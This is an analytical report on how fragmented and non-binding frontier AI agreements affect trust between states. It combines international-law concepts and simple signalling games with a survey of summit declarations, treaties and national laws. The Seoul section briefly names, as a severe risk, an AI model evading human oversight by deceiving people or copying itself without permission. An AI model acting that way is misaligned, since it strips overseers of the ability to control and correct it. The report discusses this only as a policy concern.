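# Fragmented and Non-Binding AI Governance and Its Effect on Trust Between States

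## Kinds of commitment and how they affect trust

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Governments care about these models because a single model can write software, answer scientific questions and find weaknesses in computer networks, and because a rival with a better model might gain a military advantage.

No single text governs frontier AI. Governments have signed summit declarations, passed national laws and made private arrangements with developers. Developers have published safety policies, and heads of state have made promises in speeches. Governance is called fragmented because these texts have different members, define their terms differently and have no ranking among them. Many are also non-binding, meaning that the parties state what they intend to do without taking on a legal duty to do it. Some observers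 think that scattered, unenforceable promises weaken trust between states, while others think that a loose set of arrangements works well enough. A third group thinks that rivalry between states would limit trust whatever form the agreements took. Judging between these views requires some terms from international law and a little game theory.

### The forms a commitment can take

A treaty is an agreement by which states intend to bind themselves under international law. Governments usually sign it first and ratify it later, often after a vote in parliament. States make a declaration, such as the closing text of a summit, without intending to bind themselves legally. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues point out in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000) that a declaration could match a treaty exactly in substance and still be a very different instrument.

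A leader's speech can commit only the leader's own government. A readout is one government's account of a meeting. The other government has not signed or otherwise accepted it, and can publish a different account of the same conversation.

Some commitments involve AI companies. A government may sign a memorandum of understanding with a developer, for instance to test a model before its public release. A developer may also publish its own policy on which dangers it will test for and what precautions it will take, and can change that policy at any time. Neither is a promise between states, but foreign governments may still treat a company's conduct as evidence about the state behind it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, cites research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's capabilities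 as an extension of American state power.

Domestic law is the most binding of these forms within a country, but it is not a commitment to anyone outside it. A statute can bind every developer that does business in the country, and regulators and courts can enforce it. Foreign governments generally cannot enforce it, however, and the legislature that passed it can repeal it.

### What "binding" means

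An agreement is legally binding if its parties intended it to create legal duties. The principle of *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept") then applies. According to Abbott and colleagues, a state must perform such commitments in good faith even where its own law conflicts with them, and it may not drop them because its preferences have changed. A state is responsible for a breach even if no official intended it. The injured state can claim reparation and may also retaliate in proportion, for example by withdrawing an equivalent trade concession.

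A binding agreement therefore may have no central authority to enforce it, and it need not be permanent. A state can plead self-defence or necessity, or argue that important conditions have changed, and many treaties let a party leave after giving notice. Under a non-binding agreement, a government can still protest and retaliate politically, but it has no legal claim.

The line between binding and non-binding agreements is blurry. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, was still trying to clarify it in 2026. Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* gives the Commission's provisional definition of non-binding agreements, which covers written agreements among states and international organisations that do not, "as such", create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international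 law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. For example, a non-binding text can help show how states interpret a treaty they have already joined.

Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported for the Commission's drafting committee that a clause disclaiming legal force is "normally sufficient" to identify the parties' intention. The committee declined to make such a clause conclusive because the rest of the text might contradict it, for example by setting up a procedure for settling disputes. Calling a text a memorandum does not decide its status either, and Fife cited a case between Somalia and Kenya in which the International Court of Justice looked beyond that label. He left it to a later commentary to address situations where one government regards a document as binding and the other regards it as non-binding. Such disagreement is an obvious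 source of mistrust, since each government could sincerely accuse the other of bad faith.

The committee also excluded private entities from its work, so a memorandum between a government and an AI company falls outside the definition. Any legal force such a memorandum has must come from national law.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Legal force is only one of the three scales on which Abbott and colleagues place an agreement:

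- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties.
- Precision is the degree to which the rule states unambiguously what conduct it requires, permits or forbids.
- Delegation is the degree to which the parties have given someone else, such as a court or an international organisation, authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

A commitment's legal force, its precision and the authority it delegates can each vary independently. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was binding, but it mostly used general language to encourage action. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise and elaborate rules, but its drafters delegated little authority to implement them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, although its signatories explicitly denied it legal force. The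 World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three.

Precision and delegation affect each other. A vague rule can work well where a court can interpret it, as American courts did with the broad terms of the Sherman Antitrust Act. Most areas of international relations have no such court, so states interpret the rules that are supposed to restrain them. If a state promises to develop AI "responsibly" and nobody is appointed to decide what that means, a suspicious government has almost nothing to hold it to. A precise rule is not necessarily strict. Abbott and colleagues borrow an example in which motorists normally drive at 50 miles per hour, and a sign telling them to drive slowly may slow them more than a limit of 55.

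The table applies the scales to the forms described above. The placings are typical ones, and particular texts will depart from them.

| Form | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | High | Anything from vague to exact | Sometimes a court or inspectorate, often little |
| Declaration | None in law | Often low | A forum or secretariat at most |
| Speech or readout | Normally none in law | Usually low | None |
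| Government–company memorandum | Depends on national law | Can be high, but outsiders may not see the terms | Government testers may get access without power to decide |
| Company policy | Mostly the company's own word | Varies widely | Usually little; the company judges itself |
| Domestic law | High at home, none towards other states | Often high | Regulators and courts |

None of this shows that more law is better. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalisation so that researchers could ask whether legalisation increases it, and they say that softer arrangements may suit parties with diverse interests. They also leave open whether binding texts affect conduct much differently from non-binding ones when neither is backed by a court. They offer only indirect evidence that the difference might matter. States take great care over how they frame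 agreements, which suggests that states think it does.

Non-binding commitments have practical advantages. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a British research programme's summary of its work on technology governance, lists speed, adaptability and the ease of attracting participants. It attributes the last two to the lack of a built-in penalty for non-compliance. But without such a penalty, an insincere government can also make the promise freely, so the form of a commitment can affect trust.

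### Trust in a simple game

Trust here means one party's estimate of the probability that another will keep a promise when it could gain by breaking it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a closely related idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), defining trust as the probability that the other side prefers returning cooperation to exploiting it. The game below follows his approach. Its payoffs are illustrative and do not measure anything about real AI programmes.

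Two states are developing frontier AI. Each must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain (perhaps by holding back a dangerous model until testers have finished with it) or to race. One state's payoffs are these:

| | The other restrains | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A state with these payoffs does not want to cheat. If it expects the other state to show restraint, it prefers restraint too, because that gives it 4 rather than 3. If it expects the other to race, it prefers to race, because that gives it 2 rather than 0. Two such states can therefore end up racing only because each fears the other will. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts.

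Restraint does at least as well as racing only if the other state is at least two-thirds likely to restrain too. Let *p* be the probability that the other state restrains. Restraint earns 4 if the other state restrains and nothing otherwise, so its average payoff is 4*p*. Racing earns 3 if the other state restrains and 2 otherwise, so its average payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint does at least as well when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. Even a well-meaning government that thinks the other side more likely than not to restrain will therefore race if it puts the probability at 60%, because restraint then averages 2.4 and racing 2.6.

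Some states may have worse intentions. Suppose an insincere state gets a payoff of 5 for racing while the other restrains, compared with 3 for a sincere state. Racing is then the insincere state's best choice whatever the other does. In Kydd's model, each government knows its own type but has to guess the other's, and a promise is useful only to the extent that it improves that guess.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

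Say a government starts with a probability of 1/2 that the other state is sincere. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that sincere states will restrain and insincere ones will race. The other state now announces that it will restrain. Every sincere state would make this announcement, and so would a share *q* of insincere ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new level of trust as

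(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + *q*/2) = 1/(1 + *q*).

| Share of insincere states that make the statement (*q*) | Trust afterwards | Enough for restraint? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | Just |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | Yes |

In the first row, the announcement is cheap talk. It is as easy for an insincere state to make as for a sincere one, so every kind of state makes it and trust doesn't change. A costly signal is a statement or action that burdens insincere states more than sincere ones, so fewer insincere states send it and *q* falls. When trust starts lower, signals must be more selective. If trust begins at 1/4, the share of insincere states willing to make the statement has to drop to 1/6 before trust reaches 2/3.

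*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) gives the classic account of how leaders make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, so that they will be penalised later, typically by voters or other domestic audiences, if they do not follow through. Or they can sink costs, incurring them up front, as when a government mobilises troops. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces hand-tying to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s on how the United States could make its threats to fight believable. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged the puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case.

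In October 2023 CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the distinction between tying hands and sunk costs to AI. Its examples of tying hands include unilateral policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test models. Licensing and registration requirements count as sunk costs. On this view, a non-binding statement can be a credible signal if some audience will punish its author for breaking it. A treaty normally increases the penalty because the other parties gain legal claims, but legal form alone does not guarantee a penalty. Abbott and colleagues mention formally binding "political treaties" that states do not expect one another to observe once interests or circumstances change.

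A state can also signal that it is trustworthy by taking a risk. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His later book models this as a two-round game with smaller stakes in the first round. If those stakes are too small, an insincere state will cooperate to set up a bigger betrayal later, but if they are too large, even a sincere state won't take the chance. Kydd showed that for rational players there is a range of stakes in between at which only sincere states cooperate, however little the players trust each other at the start.

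Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, ran Kydd's game with laboratory participants and found them harder to reassure than the model predicts. Middling stakes worked best, as predicted, but cooperation was much rarer than predicted. Even the most credible signals left players quite uncertain, and low initial trust made reassurance considerably harder. Laboratory participants are not governments, so this is limited evidence about diplomacy, but it is a good reason to trust the direction of the effects in such games more than their size.

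AI adds what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may look small to a state that has since gained an overwhelming advantage. In the game, an insincere state gains 5 by racing against a restrained rival and 4 by keeping its word, so any penalty above 1 gives it reason to keep its word to that rival. If advanced AI raised the prize from 5 to 50, the penalty would have to exceed 46. It is unclear that voters would impose even a modest penalty on a leader who broke a promise to an adversary when their own country benefited. Patell and Guest also describe a type shift problem, in which governments change hands and the people in them may want different things once dominance is within reach. They still conclude that a rival needs only modest extra reassurance if it doubts that such an advantage is possible or that the leading state would abuse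 it.

### How verification differs from trust

Verification means checking whether a party does what it has promised, without relying on its word. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists what this would cover for frontier AI: training details, safety measures, the behaviour of systems, their use after training and the computing resources behind them. The report credits verification with "enabling trust", which is fair as a loose description, but in the game verification can make restraint worthwhile without changing what the players think of each other.

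Suppose monitoring lets a restrained state discover quickly that the other is racing, so that it can resume its own work before it falls far behind. Restraining alone is still bad, but its payoff rises from 0 to 1. The expected payoff is now 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, for restraint and still 2 + *p* for racing. The trust that restraint requires falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A government that starts at 1/2 would have raced before but can now restrain without lowering its expected payoff, even though it has learned nothing new about the other side's intentions. If detection were fast enough to raise the payoff from restraining alone to 2, restraint would require no trust at all.

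Costly signals raise a government's trust in another state, and verification lowers the trust it needs for restraint to be worthwhile. Together they can make restraint worthwhile when neither would alone. For example, a government might start with trust of 1/3 and hear a promise that half of all insincere states would also make. Its trust would rise to 1/2, which is still too low without monitoring. Monitoring alone would also fail, because it lowers the required trust only to 1/2, and the government started at 1/3. With both, the government's trust meets the requirement, and restraint becomes just worthwhile.

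The separation is less clear in practice. A state that plans to cheat has more reason to keep inspectors out, so agreeing to inspection is itself a costly signal, and a long run of clean inspections will also raise trust. Verification also depends on how precise the commitment is. Abbott and colleagues observe that some treaty provisions are too general for anyone to assess compliance. Better instruments would not help an inspector verify such provisions.

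## What states have agreed on frontier AI and what they require at home

Governments have produced about a dozen international texts on AI since October 2023. None of those in the table obliges a state to delay a frontier model, limit what it can do or let another state inspect it. Developers' legal duties come from domestic law, shown in the last four rows. EU law counts as domestic here because it binds companies directly across the Union.

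| Text | Date | Form | Who joined and who stayed out | Main content | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | Voluntary code for companies | G7 governments issued it and companies opt in; China is outside the G7 | Test models, manage risks, publish findings | Nobody; companies report on themselves through the OECD |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, later New Zealand; US and China in, Russia out | Study frontier risks together, build national policies | Nobody |
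| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Declarations | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers); China in neither | Link national testing bodies, work towards risk thresholds | Nobody |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | Opened September 2024 | Treaty, not yet in force | EU ratified; US, UK, Canada and Japan only signed; China and Russia did neither | Keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of the parties, once in force |
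| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Informal network | Nine countries and the EU at the start; China out | Common methods for testing models | Nobody checks the members |
| Paris Statement | February 2025 | Declaration | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; China in, US and UK out | Access, jobs, energy use, coordination | Nobody |
| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | One government's proposal | China | Cooperation through the UN, shared standards, help for poorer countries | Nobody |
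| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025; first session July 2026 | General Assembly resolution | Open to all UN members; nearly 170 states attended | Scientific assessments and a yearly discussion | Nobody; the Panel assesses AI, not states' conduct |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Declaration | 89 countries, the EU and a UN fund; US, China, UK and Russia all in | Access, skills, growth, voluntary projects | Nobody |
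| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signed July 2026 | Treaty founding an organisation | 29 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil; no G7 or EU state, no India | Cooperation on AI development and governance | No inspection role announced |
| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | Domestic regulation | Providers serving the public in mainland China | Security assessment, filing, content controls | Cyberspace Administration of China |
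| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Applied from August 2025 | EU law | Developers that supply the EU market | Documentation, risk assessment, incident reports | European Commission |
| California's frontier AI law | January 2026 | State law | Developers of the largest models | Published safety framework, incident reports | State emergency office and attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | State law | Large frontier developers | Published safety plans, incident reports | State financial regulator and attorney general |

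### The summit declarations

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw particular safety risks at the "frontier", a term that also covered some narrower systems that could cause harm. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional. Rivals had accepted the same description of the danger, which mattered because a government that sees no danger has no reason to restrain itself.

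The signatories' commitments were weak compared with their assessment of the risks. They resolved to keep cooperating, to study the risks together and to build "respective" policies at home, which could differ with national circumstances. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities, but only in a "context-appropriate" way. A government could plausibly claim to have kept these commitments without passing any law.

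The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more substantive agreements among fewer participants. The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a declaration and an annex on safety science. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. China did not join any of the three texts, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published together in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

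The ministers' statement is the most specific of the summit texts. It says that, without safeguards, a model could be severely dangerous if it could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the following summit in France.

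The statement from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contains no thresholds and does not mention frontier models. Its signatories noted the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits but focused mostly on wider access to AI, the labour market, energy use and market concentration. No government had broken a promise, since the ministers in Seoul had only stated an ambition, and some of them represented countries that did not sign in Paris. But foreign officials who had hoped to hold any government to the threshold plan had no binding commitment to cite.

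Accounts differ on how many signed in Paris. The official text released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The list includes China and India but not the United States or the United Kingdom. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64, which probably includes later additions. HCAMag also reported that the United Kingdom said it did not sign because the text did not offer enough of practical use on global governance.

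The EU approved the Paris statement explicitly as a non-binding instrument. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, recorded the vote in a notice headed *End of Written Procedure* (2025), where it listed the statement under "Approval of an NBI" (non-binding instrument). Every delegation voted in favour, four days before the summit opened.

The United States and the United Kingdom rejoined the summit declarations in February 2026 by endorsing the one from New Delhi. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, the text posted by the Embassy of India in Belgrade (2026), lists 87 countries, including Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, as well as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the Indian technology ministry's count to 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's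 *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

The declaration these governments endorsed commits them to very little. The short document uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "frontier". Endorsers "take note" of a charter on spreading AI resources, a collection of successful uses and a playbook on training workers. In one sentence, they recognise both that security matters and that voluntary measures led by industry have value. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

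Over the four summits, the number of signatories grew from 28 countries to 89, while the texts moved away from dangerous models. This partly reflects the hosts' priorities. India wanted a summit about access and development, which is what most governments want from AI diplomacy, and a text on that subject need not mention bioweapons. But rival states can learn almost nothing from the New Delhi signatures about how each other will behave. The refusals to sign in Paris were more informative, because they at least showed that two governments objected to something in the text or to its omissions.

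### Company reporting and government testing

In October 2023 the Group of Seven, a club of large advanced economies, issued an eleven-point code of conduct addressed directly to developers, under a process that Japan had started at its Hiroshima summit. The group asks companies to look for risks before and after they release a model, publish its capabilities and limits, protect it against theft and share information about incidents. The leaders in Seoul promised to keep supporting the code's use.

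The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies that take part answer a standard questionnaire about how they assess risk, secure their models and govern themselves. The OECD publishes the answers so that readers can compare companies. It does not inspect laboratories to check the answers, and companies that decline to take part face no penalty. Foreign governments therefore get more orderly claims but still have to take the companies' word for them.

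Some governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to test advanced models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, leaders stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of these institutes. They said its members might exchange or jointly create tests, monitor incidents, and share information about models "as appropriate".

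The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes the work more narrowly. The members try to agree on how to test a model, so that a result means the same thing in every member country.

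China is not a member of the network. This is a serious gap because shared measurement methods would be most useful between governments that distrust each other, whereas Canada and Japan have other reasons to believe American test results. The network also does not examine its own members. It can help two institutes agree that a model is dangerous, but it has no authority to ask why a member's government allowed the model's release.

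### What the United Nations session produced

The UN's strength is that every state belongs to it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments by consensus. The Paris signatories had earlier reaffirmed their commitment to both. Governments have been better at keeping promises to set up forums than at pursuing the risk thresholds discussed in Seoul. Forums are easy to set up and do not require any state to give up an advantage.

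The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), which carries the UN's announcement. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. In a preliminary report prepared over three months and released shortly before the governments met, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. A shared assessment might narrow disagreements about how dangerous the technology is, but it cannot settle whether a particular state is behaving well, because the panel has no mandate to investigate individual states.

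The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and was the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three international lawyers. It did not produce an agreement. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) summarised the outcome as a call for an inclusive and collaborative system, and reported that participants also urged a move from abstract ethics to implementation. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027.

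The participants' written statements differ in whether they mention human rights. The lawyers at EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries. Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly grounded their positions in human rights law. Japan's omission suggests that the divide is not simply between democracies and their rivals. Many states wanted some coordination, but the lawyers found very little in the statements about which forum should stop AI development from becoming a threat to peace or security. Universal access to the technology was the recurring theme, and the lawyers thought it could lead to commitments.

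In written submissions to the UN's consultations, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. That ranking makes sense for a government with no frontier developer of its own, but it means that states in a forum where each has an equal seat will tend to discuss issues other than the one that most worries the United States and China about each other.

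The mandate is narrower still. Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that the Dialogue dealt with civilian AI and warned that the same models and chips had already reached the battlefield (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Co-chair Rein Tammsaar presented the Dialogue as an effort to reduce fragmentation, but so far it has added another forum without replacing any of the existing ones.

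*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, as saying that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". It also describes the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN launched in the same week. The commission's forty-odd members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE. Its task is to widen access and build trust, and it has no regulatory role.

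### China's plan and its new organisation

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. The 13-point plan treats the UN as the main channel for cooperation and calls for shared technical standards, open-source development and help for poorer countries. It is not binding, even on China. In the same month, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva meeting closed.

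The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as promoting cooperation and ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The provisions Xinhua reported cover the organisation's purposes and principles, not what members may build. Xinhua is China's state news agency and not a neutral source, but it would have had good reason to publicise any stronger commitment.

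The fullest list of founders is in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from the car and technology site Supercar Blondie. The list is probably right, because its ten African and twelve Asian members match the regional totals in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). It includes Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not India or any member of the G7 or the EU.

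WAICO is partly a rival bloc, but its membership overlaps with that of other international AI initiatives. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya signed at Bletchley alongside the United States, and Kenya helped found the network of testing institutes. Guterres attended WAICO's signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping, China's president, announced in 2023. Countries can evidently join China's organisation without leaving others. The overlap is less reassuring for the United States and China, because WAICO does not give them another forum to which both belong.

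Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the founding agreement a treaty. If that is correct, the Council of Europe's convention is no longer the only binding international text specifically about AI. However, the Shanghai agreement creates an organisation, while the convention would require governments to act on AI at home.

### The Council of Europe convention

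The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that AI systems within its scope are consistent with human rights and do not undermine democratic processes. They must also provide remedies for people harmed by these systems and adopt procedures for assessing risk. Because the convention is a framework, each government can choose how to meet most of these duties.

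The convention has not yet entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. In September 2026 the EU was the only party to have ratified, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* dates that ratification to 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

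Many more governments have signed. The United States and the United Kingdom signed early, Canada and Japan on the second day of the Paris summit, and Albania in June 2026. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. But a signature does not oblige a government to carry out the treaty.

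Portfolio draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the result "expressive hard law" because it has the form of binding law but so far mainly expresses support. A government gains a reputation for backing the first AI treaty without having to change its own rules. Some of the delay is ordinary, since parliaments and ministries take time, but Portfolio also suggests a political reason. Once the convention enters into force, a conference of the parties will begin to interpret it and follow how governments apply it. Over time, the conference could turn broad wording into firmer expectations, even though it will not be a court.

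Even in force, the convention would cover only part of frontier AI. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. The article also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use. The convention would therefore do little to reassure a rival state worried about a military model or about a powerful model that a laboratory is keeping for itself.

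The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI applies fully to public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. As a compromise, each party must address the risks from other private actors but can choose how, and must declare its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database entry, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, records that Norway declared it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine opted for "other" appropriate measures. Two parties to the same treaty could therefore have rather different obligations regarding AI developers.

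China and Russia have not signed. China took no part in the negotiations, and the convention allows its parties to invite such states only after it has entered into force. Slow ratification in Europe therefore also prevents the parties from inviting China, the state whose membership would matter most for relations with Washington.

### Competing strategies

National strategies show what governments intend to do without such commitments. The United States published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, three days before China published its own plan. The US plan's three parts cover faster innovation, more data centres and power, and international diplomacy and security. It calls for exporting American hardware, models and software to allies as a package, tightening export controls on chips, and countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It criticises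 work at the UN, the OECD and the G7 for favouring burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. It also acknowledges the dangers of frontier models and directs CAISI to test them for national security risks.

China presents itself abroad as a supporter of the UN and of developing countries. Its domestic plans are also competitive. A 2017 plan set the goal of becoming the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life within a decade. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission promised public money for large computing centres and aimed to help European developers catch up while keeping the EU's regulatory approach.

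A strategy is mainly a promise to a government's own officials and industries, but it can also affect trust abroad. When a state announces that it means to win a race, other states have some reason to take it literally, because the state said so even though it was awkward for its diplomats. China's offer of cooperation may be sincere, but it is easier to discount, because China would want to make that offer to the developing world whether or not it meant it.

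### The laws that bind developers

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest binding rules for frontier developers. Since August 2025, any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

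Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a developer has used more than a set amount of computing power in training. Their developers must:

- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce risks that could spread across the Union;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion.

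The Commission can fine a model's developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect in August 2026, a year after the duties did, so the EU has very little record of enforcement yet.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the duties themselves are legally binding, unlike the commitments in the summit texts. A company that follows the code has a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, and one that refuses must demonstrate it by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta declined, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

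The United States has no comparable federal law, so individual U.S. states have acted. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and release a report when they deploy a new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to report it to an authority that can respond. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

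New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also legislated on frontier developers. The future of these state laws is uncertain because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

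China regulates AI mainly through rules for particular services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover systems that produce text, images, sound or video for the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. They must also exclude content that the state prohibits, including material that threatens its authority. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for stronger AI risk monitoring and safety supervision.

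California, China and the EU all regulate AI in the name of safety, but the harms they cover only partly overlap. California's legislature focused on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone kill dozens of people. China's regulators have concentrated on information and social stability, though their standards also address other harms. European law covers both large-scale risks and ordinary rights. The duties also begin at different points. China's measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, whereas California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

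### Why these laws promise nothing abroad

If a developer in California conceals a serious incident, the state's attorney general can sue. The company's duty under the statute is to California, so the Chinese government could not sue even if the same model later caused damage in China. Beijing might not learn of the incident, because the Office of Emergency Services can keep reports confidential and the annual summaries required from 2027 will be anonymous.

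California could not on its own give China a binding promise to keep the state's AI law in force, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for their agreements with foreign powers. The federal government could make such a promise, but it has not done so and is looking for ways to challenge laws of this kind. Likewise, if the Cyberspace Administration stopped assessing a Chinese model, an American official could complain, but China would have broken no obligation to the United States.

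The EU Act reaches further than either, since American and Chinese companies must obey it when they sell in Europe. But they answer to European regulators, so the US government gains no right to see what a Chinese developer has told the Commission. The Act also may not cover a model that the developer never offers in Europe.

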